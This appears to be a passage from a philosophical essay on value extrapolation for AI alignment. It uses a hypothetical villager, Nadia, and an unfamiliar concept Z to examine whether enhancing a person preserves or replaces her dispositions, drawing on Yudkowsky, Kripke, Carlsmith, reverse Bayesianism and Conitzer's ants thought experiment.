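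The designer could also install the concept of Z directly. For an unfamiliar concept that the person could learn, such as variance, the designer would copy the changes that lessons would have made to her brain. No lessons would have taught her Z, so the designer would have to invent the changes.

The designer also has to invent how the enhanced Nadia feels about Z. Some concepts come with an attitude, and the philosopher Bernard Williams called ethical concepts of this kind "thick". A child who learns what "cruel" means normally also learns to disapprove of cruelty. Two enhanced versions of Nadia could both pick out the plans that have Z but respond to them differently. If the designer connects Z to whatever makes her respond to people being hurt, she will probably reject the plan. If the designer connects Z only to her ability to sort plans, she may treat it as no more relevant than the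 color of the paper.

The deepest change would be a new faculty, such as an emotion that no human has. Perhaps nobody could fully understand humiliation without being able to feel shame. If understanding Z similarly requires a new emotion, giving her more memory would not be enough. But a new emotion would compete with her old ones whenever she made a decision, so it could alter her judgments about everything else.

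Yudkowsky discussed a similar problem with infants. If an AI extrapolated only what is in the mind of a six-month-old, it might produce a "super-infant" rather than an adult. The infant's genes and parents guide its development into an adult, and its mind contains no plan for this. Nadia's mind may contain just as little guidance on how she should develop a faculty no human has ever had.

A designer who wanted all five changes would also have to choose one of 120 possible orders for them. If Nadia learned Z before gaining a new emotion, she might form an opinion too settled for the emotion to change.

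### How two proposals describe the process

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI starts with Fred's brain state and its own knowledge of the world, does "something complicated", and produces an estimate of what Fred would want. He calls the complicated part the *dynamic*, and he points out that using this name for a process doesn't ensure that it finds what Fred would want. For example, someone could give the same name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and finds messages in the plant's waving leaves.

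The dynamic would change Fred's feelings as well as his intellect. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. The AI models a Fred with less hatred, finds that he is horrified by the decision, and concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. This seems right, but the AI had to let one part of Fred overrule another. It could use Fred's beliefs and hopes to choose between them, but it may not be able to use Nadia's to choose which of her feelings should determine the answer about Z.

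Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how shaky an extrapolation is. *Spread* is how unpredictable or random the result is. For example, if Fred had years of education and then wrote an AI, different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. *Distance* could be very large for the verdict of a Nadia who understands Z, because the present Nadia could not understand the reasons for it.

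He thought that distance should weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody now can follow. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today. By the same rule, a distant Nadia's objection to the plan would count for more than her approval. Later in the same essay, he demoted his rules about influence to possible additions, worrying that they would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one.

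He also suggested letting nearer selves make the decision about very distant ones. He could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want "a comprehensible reason". A slightly enhanced Nadia might be able to give the present Nadia such a reason, for example that each enhancement so far has revealed mistakes that she later recognized. This would be a reason to trust further enhancement in general, though the evidence would come from questions she could check.

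Christiano was formalizing what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, which means specifying a goal by a process for finding it. In his proposal, the simulated human who reflects for centuries also has powerful computing resources. If Nadia were that human and had enough computing power, she could run altered copies of herself, study how they turned out, and adopt the changes she trusted. She would then be choosing *e* herself, one step at a time, taking as long as she liked over each step.

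This gives Nadia more say than a designer who picks her enhancement in advance, but somebody still has to choose her starting conditions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers whether the modeled person should get hungry. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But the ability to suffer seems to be an important part of the empathy behind people's ethical beliefs, so perhaps the modeled person should get hungry but make decisions only after eating. The author also thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, so the simulated surroundings may matter too. The post objects that such choices hide value decisions inside implementation decisions, and that "what is right and wrong?" has turned into "how long do we run the simulation?", a question on which nobody has strong intuitions.

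If the process stops once Nadia no longer changes her mind, she may have settled on a bad view. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* warns that processes like this have many stable end states, and that a stable state need not be good. Errors also tend to make the process settle too early, because a mistake that leads into a stable state is never undone. Suppose Nadia has a 1% chance each century of slipping into a view she will never reconsider. After fifty centuries, she has about a 40% chance of being stuck with one. She would not want to reconsider it, so her satisfaction with the result would be little evidence that the process went well.

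She would also be choosing her early improvements before she understood Z. She might reasonably begin by making herself calmer, since calm people reason better. But if Z has a flaw that only an easily upset person would notice, this first change would be a mistake, and no later version of her could detect it.

### Kripke's enlarged brain

Kripke's reply to idealized dispositions in arithmetic applies to all of these designs. A dispositionalist might say that Nadia means addition by "+" because under ideal conditions, with a larger brain and a much longer life, she would give the right answer to any sum. Kripke asked how to describe those conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates his reply into two parts.

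The dispositionalist could describe the conditions without mentioning what Nadia means or intends, by supposing that someone stuffs her brain with extra matter and keeps her healthy for long enough. Kripke answered that we have no idea what would happen. She might go insane, or even start following a rule like quaddition. Guardo adds, in remarks he calls speculative, that enlarging a brain this way would drastically reorganize it, unlike connecting a new printer to a computer.

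The dispositionalist could instead stipulate that the enhanced Nadia can carry out her intentions for numbers she cannot now grasp. She would then answer with the sum, but only if she intends to add, and the skeptic asked the dispositionalist to establish that she does.

Both problems also arise with values. A designer could specify how many neurons to add to the model, how to connect them and how long to run it, but would have little idea what the resulting Nadia would say about Z or why anyone should listen to her. Or the designer could ask for a Nadia who understands Z "and judges it correctly by her own standards". Her standards don't determine how to judge Z, so the designer would be assuming the answer the enhancement was supposed to provide.

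The problem is worse for values, because a machine could catch a badly enlarged brain's mistakes in sums but not these. Suppose an enhanced Nadia says that Z is so terrible that she would rather let the village flood. The designers could treat this as madness and try again, or as the first sign that somebody has understood Z. If they kept trying until she said something sensible, they would only be getting back their own idea of what is sensible. Arbital similarly warns that if a project tried a dozen definitions of CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

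Kripke's first objection is partly about ignorance, which an AI could reduce more than a philosopher could by reflection alone. If a designer specified every detail of the enhanced brain and its surroundings, a powerful enough AI could simulate them and find out what the enhanced person would say. But the designer would learn the answer for only one of a great many possible designs.

Kripke also did not prove that every other description of ideal conditions is circular. Guardo notes that Kripke said only that "a little experimentation" would reveal how futile it is to look for a non-circular one. A designer could try requiring the enhanced Nadia to agree with her recorded verdicts on familiar plans, to reason without contradicting herself, and to pick out plans with Z as reliably as the AI does. These conditions are not circular, because they don't mention whether Z is unkind. They would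 also rule out the potted plant and many broken minds. However, several quite different Nadias could meet all of them and still disagree about whether Z is unkind.

### Eight enhanced Nadias

Suppose three design choices remain, each with two defensible options. The designer can install the concept of Z, or give Nadia more working memory and teach it to her. She can think the plan over alone or with other people who have had the same enhancement. Her capacity for sympathy can stay as it is or grow along with her intellect. This gives 2³ = 8 enhanced Nadias. All eight meet the conditions above, and each says whether she still accepts the plan as kind now that she understands Z. In this invented example, they answer as follows:

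| How she gets the concept, and her company | Sympathy unchanged | Sympathy enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Installed, alone | accepts | accepts |
| Installed, with others | accepts | rejects |
| Taught, alone | accepts | rejects |
| Taught, with others | accepts | rejects |

Five of the eight accept the plan and three reject it. Nadia's disposition contains no answer about Z for the eight to be right or wrong about, so the majority is not evidence for accepting the plan. It would be evidence if there were a correct answer and the eight were separate attempts to measure it. For example, if each attempt had a 70% chance of being right, the errors were independent, and acceptance and rejection were equally likely beforehand, a result of five to three would make acceptance about 84% likely to be correct.

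The vote also depends on how the designer divides the options. Sympathy could be enlarged toward the villagers, toward strangers, or toward people not yet born. Suppose each of these gives the same verdicts as the right-hand column. There are now sixteen Nadias, of whom seven accept the plan and nine reject it. The majority has changed, although nobody has learned anything about the plan or about Nadia. The designer could keep the original result by giving each kind of sympathy a third of a vote, but then the weights would come from the designer.

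Weighting the votes by strength of feeling does not avoid this. Yudkowsky did not want simple majority votes between different people, and he thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. By the same reasoning, the three Nadias who are horrified by the plan would count for more than the five who find it mildly pleasant. But all three have enlarged sympathy and probably feel more strongly about everything, so the designer would be giving their votes extra weight for feelings the designer had strengthened.

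If the designer picks one route and ignores the others, that choice can change the result. Every version of Nadia accepts the plan if her sympathy stays as it is, but three out of four reject it if her sympathy grows. Deciding which route changes her less is a value judgment, because it depends on what matters about her. Leaving her sympathy alone may seem neutral because it changes fewer traits. But somebody who thinks the balance between her intellect and sympathy makes her kind would say that enlarging both changes her less, since a tenfold increase in intellect alone would greatly alter that balance.

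The designer could ask the present Nadia which enhanced version of herself she prefers, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's condition that people's wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". She can understand some of the options well enough to have a preference. Suppose she wants to think alone and would like to become more sympathetic, but has no view on whether someone should install the concept or teach it to her. Her preferences narrow the eight versions to two. The one with the installed concept accepts the plan and the one who was taught the concept rejects it, so the designer must still choose between them.

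Asking the enhanced Nadias which design is best might not help either, since each could prefer her own. They may criticize each other as too cold or too sentimental, depending on how sympathetic each was designed to be. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own criterion. He was content with that as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable if the end points are all good, but the designer doesn't know whether a future in which plans with Z go ahead would be good.

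If all eight Nadias had accepted the plan, the three choices would not have mattered for this plan, and that would be a better reason for confidence than a vote of five to three. But the designer would have tested only the choices that came to mind. A fourth choice, such as whether Nadia gets hungry, could still divide them.

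## Judging whether enhancement preserves or replaces the disposition

Suppose the designer settles on one enhanced version of Nadia, who studies the resettlement plan, understands Z and says that the plan is not kind. The AI can learn from this what Nadia would want only if the enhancement preserved her disposition. If the enhancement replaced it with a new one, the enhanced Nadia's verdict may be no better a guide to what Nadia would want than a stranger's.

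The disposition isn't necessarily new just because Nadia's function *d* has no value for Z and the enhanced function does. *d* only records which judgments Nadia makes in response to which inputs. Something in her produces those judgments, and it might also produce a judgment about Z if Z reached it in a form it could use. The preservation view is that this happened, so whatever makes Nadia withdraw the word "kind" when she hears of a deception also made the enhanced Nadia withdraw it because of Z. The replacement view is that something else made the enhanced Nadia withdraw it.

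### The glass on Alpha Centauri

The simplest argument for preservation comes from Blackburn's reply to Kripke. A glass from Nadia's kitchen will never break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, because it would decay long before it got there. Yet it seems right to call it disposed to break there, since it would break if it arrived intact and someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an extended disposition, meaning what the glass would do if the disposition it has on earth could operate in a place it can't reach. Blackburn thought that people who add have extended dispositions too. Nadia will never get to certain sums, but the disposition she shows with small numbers would produce the right answers if it could operate on large ones. Blackburn was not discussing values, but applied to them, his argument would be that enhancement lets Nadia's disposition operate on concepts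 she can't understand now, without changing the disposition itself.

Martin and Heil defended a similar view by appealing to dispositions that exist but are blocked from showing, like the fragility of a glass packed in foam. Kripke had assumed that if something would not happen, there is no disposition for it to happen. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, agree with Martin and Heil that he was wrong. If Nadia's limited mind blocks a disposition to judge Z in the same way, enhancement removes the block without replacing the disposition.

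Learning also changes the brain. A student forms new connections when she learns what variance is, and the children Carey studied formed them when they worked out how counting works. If every change in the brain replaced a person's disposition, Nadia would lose hers each time she read a newspaper. Anyone who thinks enhancement replaces the disposition needs to explain how enhancement differs from ordinary learning.

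### Why a larger brain may not be hers

Boghossian answers Blackburn by pointing out that we can imagine the glass breaking on Alpha Centauri by changing only its location. The physical makeup that makes it fragile can stay as it was in the kitchen. But Nadia would need a different brain, and for some sums it might have to be the size of the universe. With a brain like that, she could also beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. Her wins would show how well the new brain plays, and nobody would conclude from them that Nadia, as she is, has the potential to win the world championship.

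Philosophers often treat the sentence "if Nadia had a brain the size of the universe, she would answer with the sum" as true when she gives that answer in every nearby possible world where she has such a brain. A possible world is a way things could have gone, and it is nearby if it differs little from the way they did go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in its notes that there is no nearby world where Nadia has such a brain, so the sentence cannot support any claim about what she is disposed to do now.

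Both versions are most convincing for enormous changes. If Nadia can hold four things in mind and would need to hold six to grasp Z, a world where she can hold six is close to the actual one. The chess example also concerns strength, whereas a person's values may be more like her style of play. Suppose Nadia loses most of her games because she gives up pieces for an attack and then miscalculates. If the enhanced Nadia beats Carlsen with the same sort of attack, correctly calculated, her taste for attacking may still be Nadia's even though her strength is not.

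Handfield and Bird replied to Martin and Heil that the foam is outside the glass, whereas a person's cognitive limits are part of her. They imagine a sorcerer who enchants a glass so that it loses its brittle structure whenever someone hits it. The enchantment is now part of the glass, so the glass is not fragile, and it would be odd to call it fragile but protected. They also give a more ordinary example of two people who drink milk. Joon's body does not make the enzyme that digests lactose. He can drink milk without an upset stomach by adding the enzyme to it, but he is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes the same enzyme, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant and that the enzyme masks his intolerance.

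Nadia's working memory is part of her, just as Jim's enzyme is part of him. When the circumstances make it unclear whether something has a disposition, the philosopher Sungho Choi proposed asking whether an exact duplicate of it, under the same laws of nature, could clearly have the disposition. A duplicate of the packed glass could stand on a shelf without foam, where it would clearly be fragile. But every duplicate of the enchanted glass has the enchantment, so none is clearly fragile. Likewise, every duplicate of Nadia has her working memory, so none has a verdict on Z.

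Michael Fara suggested an exception. He says that someone who gets a stomachache from lemons still has that disposition just after she drinks milk that will prevent it, even if the milk has become part of her. Handfield and Bird are not sure they agree, but they accept the exception for the sake of argument because it covers only temporary blocks. It might apply to Nadia after three glasses of wine, but not to her inability to grasp Z, which is permanent unless somebody changes her.

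If they are right, Nadia has no hidden verdict on Z for an enhancement to release. That does not prove that the enhancement replaces her disposition, because whatever produces her other verdicts might still produce a new one. But it means that her answering after the enhancement is weak evidence that the answer is hers. An iron cooking pot isn't fragile, yet it will break when struck if someone has attached a grenade with a sensitive detonator. In other cases, a mechanism gives an object a disposition just when the occasion for it arises. An AI that enhances Nadia whenever it seeks her opinion on Z would be such a mechanism. She would answer if the AI asked, even though she didn't have the disposition beforehand.

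### Experiences that teach and change people at once

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a different reason to expect replacement. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Having a child can be like this. In a more fanciful example, someone's friends have all become vampires, and they report that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. But they now have the preferences of vampires, so it is unclear how much weight a human should give their enthusiasm.

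Paul asks how people can rationally choose such experiences for themselves. If grasping Z is one of them, the enhanced Nadia may have reached her verdict by learning what Z is and applying the standards she already had, or learning what Z is may have changed those standards. A new father who starts to worry about playgrounds has learned how easily children fall, but he also loves a particular child, and he may be unable to tell how much of his worry comes from each.

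Ordinary learning can also replace a person's disposition, without any enhancement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the book can predict that he would consider it an insight after reading it, but he now considers it close to brainwashing. This possibility weakens the argument that enhancement must be harmless because people change whenever they learn.

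There is still usually a difference. When a tutor explains variance, Nadia's own brain determines which connections form, using abilities she already has, whereas a designer who installs Z determines them for her. Growing up is somewhere in between. An adult sees what is wrong with a broken promise, while at four she saw only that a friend had to wait at a gate. We trust the adult's verdict, but we may do so because adults understand promises better, without believing that she answers from the disposition she had at four.

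### Being the same person

The AI can judge whether enhancement preserves Nadia's disposition to revise her judgments without deciding whether the enhanced Nadia is still Nadia. A man who joins a strict religion at forty still owes the money he borrowed at thirty, because he is the same person, but he may now revise his judgments quite differently. Two strangers could revise their judgments about resettlement plans in exactly the same way.

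Carlsmith makes a related point about "galaxy Joe", an enhanced version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe may not be the same person as Carlsmith, but Carlsmith isn't sure why that would matter, as long as the two have the right psychological connection. The AI already relies on a similar idea when it consults a modeled person instead of Nadia herself.

So the enhanced Nadia could remember Nadia's childhood, answer to her name and insist that she is the same woman, yet revise her judgments in a new way. Those signs are not enough to show that enhancement preserved her disposition. Nobody has enhanced a person and checked whether she kept her disposition, but the AI could apply five tests.

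### Agreement on old cases

The AI can start by giving Nadia and the enhanced Nadia the same familiar inputs and comparing how they revise their judgments. It also needs to know how consistent Nadia is with herself. If she gives the same answers 95 times out of 100 when the AI asks her again a month later, an enhanced Nadia who matches her 94 times has probably changed little, and one who matches her 70 times has changed a lot. The AI should leave out any plan that has Z, Y or X, since the enhanced Nadia might disagree about it only because she sees something Nadia missed.

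Failing this test is evidence of replacement, although some of the disagreements may be corrections. For example, Nadia may have overlooked a clause in one contract and would withdraw her verdict if someone pointed it out. The AI can have the enhanced Nadia explain each disagreement using only concepts that Nadia has. Any disagreements that remain after Nadia hears the explanations are the worrying ones.

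Passing shows much less. If the original and enhanced Nadia agree on all 300 familiar cases tested, the AI can be about 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than 1% of similar cases. But that confidence doesn't extend to Z, which is unlike those cases. All eight complete rules that fit Nadia's record match her answers on every familiar input, yet four of them condemn Z. The enhanced Nadia could also pass by remembering what she used to say.

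### The same causal basis

The AI could look inside the model to see what produces the verdicts. Handfield and Bird consider a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display and a memory to match. If someone fitted a longer display and a bigger memory and left the processor alone, it would handle longer sums, and it is natural to think that the processor could add all along. Nadia passes a similar test if the AI can find the part of her that responds to deception, and the enhancement leaves that part as it was and supplies it with more material. (The modeled person may be software, so "the same part" has to mean the same organization, not the same cells.)

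To check, the AI could switch that part off in a copy of the enhanced Nadia. If the copy stops minding deception but condemns Z as firmly as before, the verdict on Z came from somewhere else, which would be strong evidence of replacement. If the copy stops minding both, the old part contributed to the verdict.

Handfield and Bird don't think the calculator answers their argument. Without any memory, its processor may do little more than add two digits and a carried 1, which doesn't look like a disposition to add long numbers. They also ask why the processor alone should determine what the calculator is disposed to do, when including its small memory would give a different answer. They call this the *privileging problem*. For Nadia, the question would be whether her limits are part of how she judges kindness. Suppose she asks first whether anyone is lying, because she can't keep much else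 in mind. It is then not obvious that removing this limit would reveal the "real" Nadia. Handfield and Bird think future neuropsychologists might solve the problem, but they complain that defenders of blocked dispositions had not begun to.

Carlsmith describes a mind for which the test would be easy. A robot that maximizes paperclips might have that goal written in one place in its program. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and then check that place to confirm that the goal had not changed. He doubts that people have a separate place for their values, because their values are tangled with their beliefs, habits and ways of thinking.

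The test can confirm that Nadia's way of responding has survived the enhancement, but not that the designer was right about what it should respond to. The designer could connect Z to the part of her that responds when people get hurt, or only to her ability to sort plans. That part stays intact either way, so the enhancement could pass the test in both cases, yet her verdict may depend on which connection the designer makes.

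### Agreement across routes

The designer can enhance Nadia in different ways, such as installing Z or teaching it to her after expanding her working memory. If two methods both preserve her disposition, and that disposition is enough to determine her verdict on Z, both must produce the same verdict. When the verdicts differ, as they did among the eight enhanced Nadias, either some methods replaced her disposition or it was not enough to determine a verdict. The AI can't tell which happened from the disagreement alone.

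Carlsmith argues that for many disagreements of this kind there may be no further fact to find. He is examining views, including ideal-advisor theories, on which what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of her would value. He thinks his idealized selves might end up with very different values because of small differences along the way, such as the order in which they read certain books. In one scenario, an idealized version of him called galaxy Joe shows him a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe considers it far more valuable than a world of happy puppies but cannot explain why in terms that Carlsmith understands. The scenario leaves open whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

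One could try to settle whether enhancement preserves or replaces a disposition by finding the correct procedure for idealizing the person. Carlsmith considers three ways to identify that procedure and concludes that no idealized self has final authority unless the person chooses to give it some. The first is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks, such as giving her full information. But people with all the facts can still have conflicting desires, and the facts don't determine which desires matter more. The second is to rely on her present opinions about procedures, but these may conflict too, and she could be mistaken about them. The third is to rely on the opinions she would have after idealization, but nearly any procedure, including brainwashing, can produce someone who approves of it. On the views Carlsmith is examining, there is also no independent truth about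 her values to check the results against.

He thinks some choices would be mistakes for him even if his idealized selves disagree about the mirrors. Eating as many bricks as possible would be one, because few plausible versions of him would spend their resources on it. Agreement across routes can therefore be informative. If the verdicts from eight routes were as random as tosses of a fair coin, all eight would agree only about once in 128 tries, so a unanimous result would be good evidence that something other than chance was producing the verdict.

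The eight routes might agree for some reason other than Nadia's disposition. They may all come from one designer with one idea of what Z is like. Carlsmith also mentions the possibility of an idea so gripping that it captures every idealized self that comes across it. If it captured all eight enhanced Nadias, they would agree whatever her original disposition was.

### Approval of each step

Brainwashed people can approve of their brainwashing, so the AI learns little by asking the enhanced Nadia whether her enhancement went well. It could instead divide the enhancement into small steps, show Nadia before each step how she would think and judge after it, and continue only if she approves.

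Suppose there are fifty steps, and her approval is reliable enough that each one independently has a 95% chance of keeping the disposition. The chance that all fifty keep it is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8%. For the whole chain to have a 95% chance, each step would need a chance of about 99.9%. The steps may not be independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, because the same flaw in the method would spoil them all, the chance for the chain could be as high as 95%. Taking fewer steps helps only if the larger steps are not much riskier, and a Nadia who is deciding on a large step has more trouble foreseeing where it leads.

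Small changes can also accumulate without anyone in the chain noticing. Suppose each step reverses a random 1% of the verdicts on familiar plans. Each Nadia agrees with the next on 99% of these verdicts, but after fifty steps the last Nadia agrees with the first on only about 68%, including those that flipped and later flipped back. The AI can catch this by comparing every version with the original Nadia on familiar cases. It can't do the same for Z, because the original Nadia has no verdict to compare with.

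Approval also differs from preservation. Nadia would like to be more sympathetic, so she might approve a step because it changes how she revises her judgments. If each successive Nadia approved the next step for a reason like this, the last could have almost nothing left of the first one's disposition. Nadia might also refuse a step that would have preserved her disposition, perhaps because the idea of tampering with a mind like hers disgusts her. Passing this test shows that each version of Nadia consented to the next change before undergoing it. That may be a reason to respect the final verdict, but it doesn't show that Nadia was already disposed to reach it.

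### Stable comparisons among old possibilities

The enhanced Nadia has something new to consider, so some of her opinions ought to change. A more forgiving test than agreement is whether she still compares the things she already knew about in the same way. Decision theorists have studied a version of this for beliefs.

A *credence* is a person's degree of confidence in something, from 0 to 1. The standard Bayesian theory covers how credences should change when someone gains evidence about possibilities she has already considered. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, writes that there is no satisfactory account of what she should do on becoming aware of a possibility for the first time. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a partial answer in 2013, called *reverse Bayesianism*. It requires the old credences to stay in the same proportions.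 *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) expresses the rule as

$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}$$

where *E* and *F* are any two events the person already had in mind, $\pi_0$ gives her credences before she became aware of the new possibility, and $\pi_1$ gives them afterward.

Suppose Nadia has a credence of 0.6 that the village's next flood will come from spring rain and 0.4 that it will come from autumn storms. Then she realizes that the dam upstream could burst. If she gives this a credence of 0.2, the other two have to share the remaining 0.8 in the same 3 to 2 ratio as before, so they become 0.48 and 0.32.

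The rule gives no reason for choosing 0.2. If she gave the dam 0.5, the others would become 0.3 and 0.2, and she would still be following the rule. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum 2021) notes that reverse Bayesianism does not fully determine the new credences, and proposes a further assumption to narrow them down. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), later models also include a person's beliefs about becoming aware of something new. Nadia could then reserve some credence for surprises in advance, which might help her decide how likely a surprise is but not whether she would welcome it.

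The philosopher Richard Bradley thinks people whose awareness grows should keep their old preferences as well as their old beliefs. On this view, if Nadia considers deceiving the villagers worse than separating old people from the neighbors who care for them, she should still think so after she understands Z. If the enhanced Nadia reverses this comparison even though Z has no bearing on it, she seems to have acquired new standards.

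Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows that it can be hard to say which comparisons should stay the same. In her first example, a guest at Bob's flat hears singing from the shower. The guest knows that Bob is a tenant and that his landlord lives there too, and she gives each a credence of 0.5 of being the singer. As far as she knows, "the singer is a tenant" is equivalent to "the singer is Bob", so she gives it 0.5 as well. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant. Under Reverse Bayesianism, her credences in "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" must stay equal. That leaves no credence for another tenant being the singer, so she can become aware of that possibility only by ruling it out.

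One could restrict the rule to pairs that the new possibility doesn't bear on, and Mahtani considers a restriction of this kind. It keeps "the landlord" and "Bob" in proportion and lets the credence in "a tenant" rise, which is what most people would expect. Her second example has the same structure, with a fair ten-pence coin in place of the singer. Someone believes that the tails side always shows a lion and then realizes that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Here is what she should think in each case if the new possibility gets a credence of 0.2:

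| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Fair coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The restricted rule treats the coin like the singer and assigns a credence of 0.4 to heads, 0.4 to lion and 0.2 to Stonehenge. Tails then gets 0.6, although the coin is fair. Since the two cases have the same form, Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could get both right.

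In her view, the difference comes from attitudes that people already had toward possibilities they had never consciously considered. If another tenant shouted from the shower, a first-time visitor to a large shared house would be mildly surprised. An old friend who had often stayed in a cozy flat, and had never heard of anyone else living there, would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so the difference in their reactions must come from something else already in their minds.

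Others have tried to repair or replace the rule. Roussos (2024) argues in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that these cases mix two stages, first revising which possibilities a person is aware of and then extending her beliefs to cover them. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson instead treats greater awareness as a greater ability to tell possibilities apart, which she thinks the orthodox theory can handle without changes.

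The same difficulty arises for Nadia's values. Suppose she gives plans with new houses on the hill 10 points and plans with new houses by the lake 5. After the enhancement, she discovers that half of the hill plans have Z, which she dislikes so much that she gives those plans −2. The average for hill plans falls to 4, below the lake plans. She still gives 10 points to hill plans without Z, so the reversal of her old comparison may only mean that she discovered something bad in the other hill plans.

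Or perhaps Nadia's 10 points were already an average. She may have formed her opinion by visiting hill villages, half of which had Z, and responding to Z's effects without knowing the cause. Then the enhanced Nadia should still give hill plans 10 points on average, perhaps 14 without Z and 6 with it. Her comparison between the hill and the lake stays the same, but her score for hill plans without Z changes. The comparison that enhancement must preserve depends on what she had already taken into account in her original score.

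In the singer and coin cases, the person's existing attitudes determined which comparisons to hold fixed. But Mahtani says her account may have exceptions, perhaps including radically new concepts and the transformative experiences Paul describes, and she does not try to explain them. Z is a radically new concept for Nadia. If she has no prior attitude toward it, the AI has no such basis for deciding which comparisons to hold fixed. Passing this test on matters unconnected with Z would still be good evidence that the enhancement had left her old priorities unchanged, but a reversal that involves Z is ambiguous.

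### How much of the disposition remains

An enhanced Nadia might do well on some of these tests and badly on others, so preservation probably comes in degrees, but those degrees are hard to put on a single scale. Suppose one enhancement changes 5% of her revisions, all about trivial matters such as the bus fare to the cemetery. Another changes only 1%, but all of those are about deception. By a simple count, the second enhancement preserves more, though most people who know Nadia would say that it changed her more. Any overall score depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each change.

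If preservation is a matter of degree, the 8% figure for the fifty steps also changes meaning. It was the chance that nothing had been lost along the way, so the final verdict might have been entirely Nadia's, though it probably wasn't. If each step is instead certain to keep 95% of whatever disposition remains, about 8% of her disposition is left at the end, so most of it has certainly gone.

This favors small enhancements, but they may not be enough for Nadia to understand Z. If she can hold four things in mind and Z requires twelve, stopping at six may preserve her disposition well without giving her a verdict on Z. Adding one item at a time would take eight steps, and if each step preserves 95% of her disposition, about 66% would remain by the time she understood Z. That figure is the share of her original disposition that remains, not the probability that her verdict is right, and it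 isn't clear what an AI should do with such a verdict.

The AI could better judge how much the verdict depends on Nadia's original disposition by putting other people through the same enhancement. This control does not come from the literature on dispositions. Suppose Omar has never minded deception and cares mainly about whether everyone gets an equal share. If the enhanced Omar condemns Z in the same terms as the enhanced Nadia, the enhancement may be producing the verdict, although Z could also be something that almost anyone would condemn. With a hundred people, the AI could check whether their original dispositions predict their verdicts. If those who object most to deception condemn Z and those who object least accept it, the verdicts depend at least partly on the original dispositions.

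The designer would also be shaping people's verdicts on Z. If the designer connects Z to people's responses to deception, their verdicts will follow their attitudes to deception. If the designer connects it to their sense of fairness, Omar may condemn the plan while Nadia accepts it. Each verdict would depend on the person's original disposition, but Nadia's would still change with the designer's choice of connection.

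## Deciding what to do where no answer exists

Suppose the AI has tried everything discussed so far, and no extension of Nadia's disposition, with or without enhancement, can justifiably be taken as her view of Z. Someone still has to decide whether the village moves before the next flood.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this situation by reversing it. A superintelligence would probably have options that human concepts fit badly, but nobody can give an example of one, for the same reason that Z has to remain a letter. So he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans, who now do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than taking good care of ants by human standards. He tells the story in seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. In each, he assumes that the arrangement is technically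 possible and asks whether it would be good for the ants.

| What the humans do | What happens to the ants |
|---|---|
| 1. Perform tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | A disease that no human has studied destroys colonies |
| 2. Maximize their own satisfaction from killing anteaters, by any means | Humans farm anteaters and release them beside colonies, where some eat many ants before they die |
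| 3. Study the world in their spare time, but act as before | Humans identify a deadly fungus, and many colonies collapse anyway |
| 4. Give the ants information and do nothing else | The ants learn where food and predators are, but remain helpless against the fungus |
| 5. Act on what they learn, but only in ways that ants can recognize | Humans lead infected ants away, but the fungus spreads and many colonies collapse |
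| 6. Anything that leaves the ants' hills and surroundings unchanged | Humans guard them against new diseases, and they never leave Earth |
| 7. Follow a council that works out what ants would want if they understood | Some ants travel at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly |

The anteater farms are a familiar kind of failure, in which someone rewards the wrong thing. The ants could not have seen the disaster coming, and nobody could explain it to them afterward, although people usually tell such stories as if anyone could have foreseen the outcome.

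An AI that only gave information could not build anteater farms. It could tell Nadia when the river will rise but do nothing about dangers she can't understand. Even a warning that people understand may not save them. Some of the ants died although the humans had told them where the predator was.

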